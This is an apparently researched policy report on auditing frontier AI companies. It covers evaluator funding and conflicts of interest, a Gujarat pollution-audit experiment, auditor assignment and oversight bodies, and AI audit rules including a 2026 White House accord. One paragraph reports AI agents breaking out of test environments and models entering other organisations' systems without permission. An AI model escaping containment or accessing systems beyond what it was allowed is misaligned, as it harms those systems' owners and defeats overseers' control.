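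For reputation to deter bad work, people must also know who did it and be willing to punish them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one AI company reported using outside organisations for evaluations but preferred not to name them, so the public cannot use that work to decide how far to trust those testers in future. If the audited companies are the only customers, a reputation for leniency may attract business.

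### Who pays the AI evaluators

Organisations that evaluate frontier AI companies disagree about whether to take money from them. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" to run their models. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It also promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. This policy is about as strict as it can be for an evaluator that still needs the companies' models.

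According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It turns down work whose payment depends on the outcome, refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluations. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still hope for another contract.

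Since then Apollo has also taken on a conflict of interest like the one that troubled accounting. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business that can weigh a public mission against profit. Apollo Research (2026) describes a separate team that builds tools for monitoring AI agents and gives priority to companies at the frontier of building or using agents. These could well include companies whose models Apollo evaluates. As a safeguard, Apollo has a "mission director", independent of the company and its investors, who is allowed to put the mission first but holds only one of three board seats.

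AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, plans pilot audits but does not mainly aim to be an auditor. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists funders including foundations, investors, an AI insurance company and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. No donor provides a majority of the funding. Five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered it credits. Brundage told Fortune that the employees who donate "would love to see more accountability", which is plausible, but METR would refuse the same gifts from current staff. The insurer also has a commercial interest in audits because it writes standards that auditors could check, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

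The large accounting firms have begun to sell AI assurance, and their professional codes forbid audit fees that depend on the findings. OpenAI applies the same rule to its outside assessors, including the security company Irregular. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers all of them payment or credits, which some decline.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this policy require assessors to get written approval before publishing their research. The contract terms and anything assessors discover by using an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The fee doesn't depend on the result, but permission to disclose the result could. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several reports. Readers still can't know what an assessor left out to make approval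 easier.

### What an unpaid evaluator can still lose

*F* in the model can represent continued access instead of a fee. An evaluator that takes no money from Larkfield may still want to test its next AI model, and a harsh report could end the evaluator's access. It might then lose donations too, since its donors give partly because it can examine AI models that nobody else can. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets also limits the methods it can use.

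Credits matter because testing agents is expensive. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of credits, which a small charity would struggle to afford. Data is harder to replace, because only the company has the transcripts, the training records and the staff who know what happened. Even a very rich evaluator would have to ask for them.

Companies also influence evaluators' methods. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI tells evaluators how to bring out its models' full abilities and asks those measuring capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This is probably good advice, because a badly equipped model looks less dangerous than it is. But an evaluator who always followed the company's instructions would tend to miss whatever the company had not thought of.

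The prospect of a future job may be the hardest conflict of interest to remove, because it affects individual auditors whatever their employer's policy. Kahn reports that the few people qualified to audit AI often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that the organisation needs people who understand the newest safety research and must compete with the labs to hire them. A researcher who writes a damning report about Larkfield may be criticising a company that will later employ them or their friends.

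Refusing company money removes the fee and the incentive to sell other services, and makes it easier for an evaluator to reject bad terms. But it also limits how many audits evaluators can do. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for evaluators as "unpredictable and insufficient". If the field relied on it entirely, some companies could go unexamined, which may be worse for the public than audits that record 8% fewer faults.

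## Ways of appointing and paying auditors that protect candour

Donations are unlikely to pay for every audit that AI companies need, so auditors need a way to take money without softening their reports. Economists tested one such arrangement with auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution audits of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit. A private firm visits three times a year, samples the factory's emissions and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose the firm and paid it. The system had safeguards on paper: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

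Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the alternative that they tested with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible factories around the state's two largest cities and picked about half at random. These factories got a new system with four parts:

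1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

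To measure false reporting, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories in the ordinary system late in the second year, without warning the auditors. Auditors there reported 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. The new system cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about five.

Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The pattern was clearest for particles in chimney smoke:

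| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

So the new system reduced false reporting but did not end it. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more breaches at the factories in the new one, which means the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining it.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that factories in the new system also polluted 28% less. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. It came from the dirtiest factories, and the average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for those that exceeded the limit many times over.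 Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on the results.

### What the experiment leaves open

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which parts improved the audits. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but there was no comparison group without them in the second year. The higher fee may also have mattered, because the old price often didn't cover the cost of taking samples. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others to work. An auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no repeat checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't assigned to factories.

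Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state, but four years later it had still not introduced on-site repeat checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). A former official said the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. This partial adoption could have shown whether random assignment and fixed fees work on their own, but 3ie reports no new measurements of how honest the audits were.

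The result from pollution audits is hard to apply to AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with a legal limit. Two competent teams might disagree about whether Heron is dangerous, though, and Larkfield might have updated it between their visits. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms that could do much the same job, while very few organisations can audit a frontier model. The regulations also fixed the format of the pollution report, so a factory could not pay for a narrower one. An AI company normally negotiates the scope of its audit, and assigning auditors at random would do little good if the company could still negotiate the scope.

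Fabrication was also widespread in Gujarat before the reforms. There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results, so the same reforms would probably have less to correct. The remaining problem may be mostly unconscious bias, which is harder to expose by repeating the measurements.

### Letting someone else choose and pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the audited company. It recommends none of them yet because there is so little evidence, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. For a level 3 audit, it would already require someone other than the audited company to pay.

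If a third party such as a regulator, foundation or industry body assigns the auditor, the company cannot choose a lenient one, and the auditor has less reason to fear losing the client. The third party might have favourites of its own, which is a good reason to choose auditors by lot. The draw should include only auditors with the right skills, so that a hacking specialist is not assigned to audit safeguards against biological weapons.

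India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random, which protects them from pressure by the factories they audit. However, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that a government officer's report prevails if it conflicts with the auditor's, and that nobody has to publish either. An official who wants a different answer can therefore still overrule the auditor. The official must give written reasons, but the public may never see them.

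A pooled levy would collect money from every AI company and pay auditors from a common fund. At a rate of 0.01%, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay $1 million, roughly the price of a level 2 audit. Whoever runs the fund could gain the influence over auditors that the client used to have. If the companies run it jointly, they may all prefer lenient auditors. Companies would also need to be assigned auditors, since a company that could spend its share of the fund on any auditor could still choose a lenient one.

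Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so Brundage and his colleagues call them "natural principals" for auditors. This incentive is stronger for ordinary losses than for disasters. If an insurer covers Larkfield for up to $100 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the larger danger. Brundage and his colleagues also think insurance suits the risks of using AI systems better than the risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage altogether.

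Customers could also pay for audits. The studies of bond ratings and factory inspections in the previous section suggest that auditors are stricter when buyers or investors pay, though those payers can also want good news. Each customer would rather read an audit that another customer has paid for, but governments are large enough to avoid this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and they could also insist on choosing the auditor.

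### Limits on auditors that the company pays

If the company keeps paying the auditor, rules can still limit what else the auditor sells, how much it earns from one client and how long it stays. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, though the evidence that consulting work harms financial audits is mixed. A complete ban on selling other services would be hard on small evaluators that rely on selling tools or tests. A narrower rule, that nobody should audit a safeguard they helped to design, seems more important. Under either rule, the auditor would still want the company to hire it again.

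Accountants' codes also treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides too much of a firm's income, typically more than 10% or 15%. An AI auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and his colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors should find clients outside the frontier companies.

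Rotation forces a company to change auditors every few years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supported mandatory rotation of audit firms before Congress rewrote the rules in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation is weak without assignment. Auditors there reported false readings even with the three-year limit in force, because a factory could replace one lenient auditor with another.

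Rotation may still help when auditors grow too familiar with a client, as the factory inspectors in the previous section seemed to. But it is expensive when each new auditor has to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, and a level 3 AI audit would need assignments that long anyway. One compromise would be to replace the lead auditor every three years and keep some of the technical staff.

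### Making a soft report risky

Repeat checks raise *p*, the chance in the previous section's model that someone exposes a lenient report. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. Duflo and colleagues report a little evidence, which they call tentative, that such checks work even without the rest of the Gujarat package. Auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients.

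A repeat check of an AI audit means little unless the company preserves the tested version of the model and its records. Otherwise anyone can blame a disagreement between the auditors on a model update. The second auditor must also have no hope of replacing the first or being hired by the company later, since either could distort the result.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a reading counted as accurate if it matched the colleges' reading. If AI auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they would be safest reporting what everyone expected, and an auditor who discovered a new danger might lose money. Larkfield could fund a bonus for accuracy on simple questions, such as how many networks Heron broke into, but not on judgements about whether a release was wise.

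Accreditation gives auditors a credential they can lose. Brundage and his colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with extra ones for specialities such as cybersecurity. In July 2025 BSI, the UK's national standards body, published a standard for organisations that audit how companies manage AI, and presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). A certificate can show that an auditor is competent, but the auditors in Gujarat had certificates too. Certification protects candour only if somebody checks the auditors' work and revokes certificates when that work is bad.

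Liability makes auditors pay for bad reports, but it can also deter good auditors. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and his colleagues worry that auditors would refuse to audit the riskiest systems, or that a company would sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They propose protecting auditors from lawsuits, but only for work done in good faith and in a way that leaves somebody liable for harm. Such a law could still punish auditors who knowingly or recklessly mislead the public. A simpler step is to make the lead auditor sign the report personally, which *Frontier AI Auditing* says has improved results in financial auditing.

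Publishing the terms of an audit lets outsiders see who chose the auditor, who paid and who could change the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation groups founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. Brundage and his colleagues say only that publishing audit terms "may improve" quality. Disclosure doesn't remove any bias, and readers may not know how much to discount a report whose auditor depends on the client. But publishing the terms costs almost nothing, and a company may be embarrassed to publish a contract that lets it veto the findings.

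### The watchdog for company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, is the nearest thing to a permanent system of repeat checks. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other scandals, because it no longer trusted accountants to supervise themselves. The board is a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

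The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and can fine or ban auditors. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. They also examine the firm's quality controls. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year. This makes leniency riskier, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient because companies choose and pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors inattentive to detail and too ready to tick boxes.

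The board has been under political pressure. According to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025), Republicans on a House committee tried in May 2025 to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian struck out the measure. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the board took 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. It completed most of those cases before Williams left.

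The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the four biggest firms the board inspects (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). He knows the work but would need to be tough on former colleagues. In April 2026 he said inspectors should use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports his view that this could allow more inspections. Using the firms' assessments would also give them some influence over which audits the inspectors examine.

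In August 2026 the board published much better inspection results for the four biggest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms have improved or the SEC has made the board more lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the board's internal process is confidential. The board still punishes some auditors, however. In November it carried out its largest-ever mass cancellation of registrations, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026).

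### Standards boards and licensed verifiers

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to revise audit methods as AI changes. They argue that inconsistent standards can do harm, presumably because a company can pick the easiest one and advertise that it passed. They also think that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that industry-led standards lack credibility.

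*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body, closer to the PCAOB, that would inspect AI auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government does, but governments would approve its standards. To make it harder to capture, Brundage and his colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and they want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove board members. The PCAOB's recent history makes that last protection look sensible, because a new administration can change a regulator when one government appoints its members and approves its budget.

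Fathom, a policy organisation that promotes private verification of AI, proposes a different system. A state government would set safety goals and license competing private bodies to test whether AI systems meet them, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California enacted a law on these "independent verification organisations" in September 2026. The Virginia General Assembly asked only for a feasibility study, while a bill in the Ohio General Assembly would have the attorney general license the verifiers. A federal draft would go further by making audits by state-licensed verifiers compulsory, according to Airia's *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*.

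Private verifiers could probably hire scarce experts and update their tests faster than a government agency. But if AI companies choose among competing verifiers, the lenient ones may attract more customers, as lenient garages did with emissions tests. If a licence from any state were valid nationally, verifiers might also get licensed in the state with the easiest rules. A licensing body could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but only if it checked enough of their work to find them, and AI companies could lobby it to check less.

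Random assignment would solve much of the first problem, because a lenient verifier would gain no extra clients. A board representing many interests might help with lobbying because it can be hard to capture, though it can also be slow. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a proposed commission on AI audit standards that would include the attorney general, the president of the state's accountancy board and a representative of workers. Neither measure has a track record in AI.

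### Hiring an auditor now

Larkfield can't wait for a public system. It could imitate one through a private contract, and these are its main choices, from best to worst:

1. **An outside trustee chooses and pays.** Larkfield puts three years of fees into a fund that it can't take back, preferably together with other AI companies. A university or foundation with no stake in them draws an auditor by lot from a qualified list, sets the scope and pays a second team to repeat a random fifth of the work. This is the closest to the Gujarat package. Its weak point is that Larkfield still picks the trustee, so it should publish the reasons for its choice.
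2. **An evaluator works without a fee.** Larkfield guarantees access for three years, whatever the first report finds, and lets the evaluator set the scope. This removes the fee and much of the fear of losing access. It ranks second because Larkfield still chooses the evaluator, and because few evaluators can afford to work this way.
3. **The outside directors hire an auditor for one fixed term.** They pay the whole fee in advance and rule out any renewal or other work for Larkfield for two years afterwards. The auditor then has much less to gain from a pleasant report, but the directors may still prefer one, and they could have shopped around before signing.
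4. **Management hires the auditor and publishes the contract.** This may find useful faults, but customers should treat the report much as they would a consultant's.

Larkfield should publish the terms in every case and require the lead auditor to sign the report. If it can afford only one addition to the third or fourth choice, it should probably pay for a repeat check by a team that someone else selects. This would give the board evidence of whether the first auditor was too lenient, which no contract can provide. Repeating a fifth of a $1 million audit might cost $200,000, or somewhat more because the second team has to learn the system.

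## What current rules and pledges require of auditors

A frontier AI company could hire a very weak auditor, or none, without breaking most of the rules that apply to it. Lawmakers have mostly told these companies to publish their safety policies and have left outside audits up to them. The strictest rules about auditors come from two neighbouring fields, social media and hiring.

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge with President Trump. Companies can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly audit. California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York City's Local Law 144 requires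 bias audits of automated hiring tools.

| Instrument and status | Who must be audited | Who chooses and pays | What independence means | Access owed | What is published | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | The six signatories | The company chooses; no rule on payment | Not defined | Not specified | Nothing required | No penalty |
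| EU code of practice: voluntary, in use since August 2025 | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", with exceptions | The company chooses; no rule on payment | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company | Enough access, information and time for the tests | A summary, if needed to deal with the risks | No penalty under the code; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
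| Digital Services Act, Article 37: in force | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | The company does both | No related consulting for a year before or after; ten-year limit; no fee that depends on the result | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | The audit report and the company's response, with redactions | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
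| SB 53: in force since January 1, 2026 | Nobody | The company, if it uses outsiders | Not defined | None | How the company uses outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act: takes effect January 1, 2027 | Nobody | The company, if it uses outsiders | Not defined | None | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Local Law 144: enforced since July 2023 | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | No part in making or using the tool; no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor | None | A summary of the results | $500 at first, up to $1,500 for later violations |

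### Europe's platform audits and AI code

The Digital Services Act has the most complete rules for auditors. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor may fear losing the client. But the law bans fees that depend on the findings and bars the auditor from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit. The platform can't narrow the scope much, because the law lists the duties that the auditor must check.

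The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The law also makes the platform publish this report, whereas most AI companies publish no such response to their evaluators' findings. But the law covers AI only where a very large service uses it, for instance to recommend videos.

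A company that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risk. It may skip this evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Since only a few hundred people do this work full-time, a company that wanted to could probably use the second exception quite often. It would have to explain itself to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, but not necessarily to the public.

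The code is stronger on what follows a model's release. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on publishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

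The AI Act still applies to a company that refuses to sign. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses them access. Among the provisions in the table and those underlying them, only this one lets a public body choose who examines a frontier model. Companies have to take this power into account even if the Commission seldom uses it.

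### Disclosure in California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier AI companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to describe their approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could probably comply by reporting that none were.

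However, SB 53 does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Larkfield promises in its framework that an outsider will audit every major release, and then skips an audit, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its framework. This gives outsiders a good reason to ask for promises there, but it may also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

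New York legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it doesn't require an audit.

### The text of the White House accord

The accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump signed the accord on September 29 with chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), along with Elon Musk for xAI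 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, holds the text, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or otherwise get into technical systems in unintended ways.
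2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company brings in an independent outsider to assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors oversee the people who run the controls, receive reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed.

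The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and said they would carry them out whether or not that happens.

This is roughly the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The board committee is the best part. Under the accord, both the internal and the outside auditors must send it their reports, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not appear to have testers who reported to the board. But even an independent committee is limited by the strength of its board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

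The accord requires the outside auditor to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but not whether those intentions were adequate. Suppose that Larkfield intends its monitoring software to read one in every 1,000 of Heron's conversations. If the software does so, the auditor will report that the control is operating as intended, although it will miss nearly every criminal who uses Heron once. A good auditor might raise the problem anyway, but a company that disliked the finding could fairly object that it was out of scope.

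The accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditor's report, or even a summary. Its stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but a report that only the directors read can do little to give them that confidence.

### Deadlines for hiring but not for finishing

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By that date, they will also announce a plan and timetable for introducing the technical controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee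 meet by then to review compliance.

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet all of its own deadlines before its auditor has examined anything. The dates also allow a company to sign its contract with the auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will check. Larkfield would do better to agree the criteria first, or at least to allow for changes to them in the contract. The board committees will probably hold their first meetings without any outside findings, since even a basic audit takes weeks.

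The White House did not name any auditors when it announced the dates. OpenAI has come closest to naming its own, because it presented its pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as part of meeting its commitments to the White House. The other five companies do not appear to have said publicly whom they will hire.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore satisfy it by hiring almost anyone, and two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work.

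Desai recommends accreditation, among other remedies, and runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Strict entry rules would suit Schellman because it already meets them. But anyone can check the accord and confirm that the definitions are missing, and a requirement to disclose commercial ties would apply to Schellman as much as to its rivals.

The missing definition matters because people already disagree about which evaluators are independent. In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation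 ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

US rules generally bar accountants from auditing a company if their spouse is one of its directors, and make the company's former employees wait before they audit the parts of the business they worked on. The accord has no similar rules, so critics are left arguing about whether METR seems trustworthy instead of whether it broke a rule, and METR can't do much to prove that it is trustworthy.

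The alternatives have problems too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations omit important measures, such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. That may be right, but Booz Allen too has a commercial interest in criticising them. Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with each other in 2025, but they didn't have to share their models with companies in a rival country. A very strict definition of independence could also exclude most of the people who understand frontier models, so disclosure and a waiting period seem more practical than a ban on former employees.

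### The case for a pledge

The accord's defenders can reasonably argue that a pledge was the only available option. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Even a willing Congress would have needed time to write a law, and the companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing. The companies can also change their methods as models change without waiting for legislators. A White House official told Curi that the companies "are not 12-year-olds" and have the most expertise.

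A joint pledge may also help a company that wants to be careful but fears falling behind its competitors. Zuckerberg described the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). If all six companies pay for auditors and give them time, none gains much by refusing. But the accord sets no minimum for how thorough the audits must be, so a company can still save time by hiring a less demanding auditor than its rivals do.

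The best evidence for voluntary checks is that companies have already allowed access that no law required. Anthropic let a METR researcher spend weeks on its internal systems, and OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts. A legal minimum might even have led to less access, if lawyers had treated it as the most the company should do.

Starting in 2023, 16 companies promised the Biden White House, among other things, to test their models with outside experts and protect the models' weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53% overall and only 17% for protecting weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but the scores suggest that companies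 keep such promises very unevenly when nobody checks.

Nobody will be obliged to check compliance with this accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that voluntary openness is good but depends entirely on the companies' goodwill. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. The signatories and the administration differ on how much the companies have achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

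The accord would be much stronger if each company copied its commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then penalise a company that failed to hire an auditor as promised, even though the federal government could not.

### What Local Law 144 produced

For more than three years, New York City has required companies to buy audits of their algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

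The audit is mainly a calculation. If a tool selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.8. Courts and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although people suing under other laws may be able to use the ratio as evidence.

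For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. The city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer can skip the audit by saying that a recruiter makes the final choice. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

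Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that fair, or employers with bad results may have avoided publishing them by deciding that the law didn't apply to them. Suppose that 100 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If ten of the employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, the published record will be badly misleading even if every auditor is honest, because ten of the 11 public reports will be good.

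For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The city had defined auditor independence but had given auditors no right to that data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city was partly to blame for the low number. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to its 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% never reached the right place. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it.

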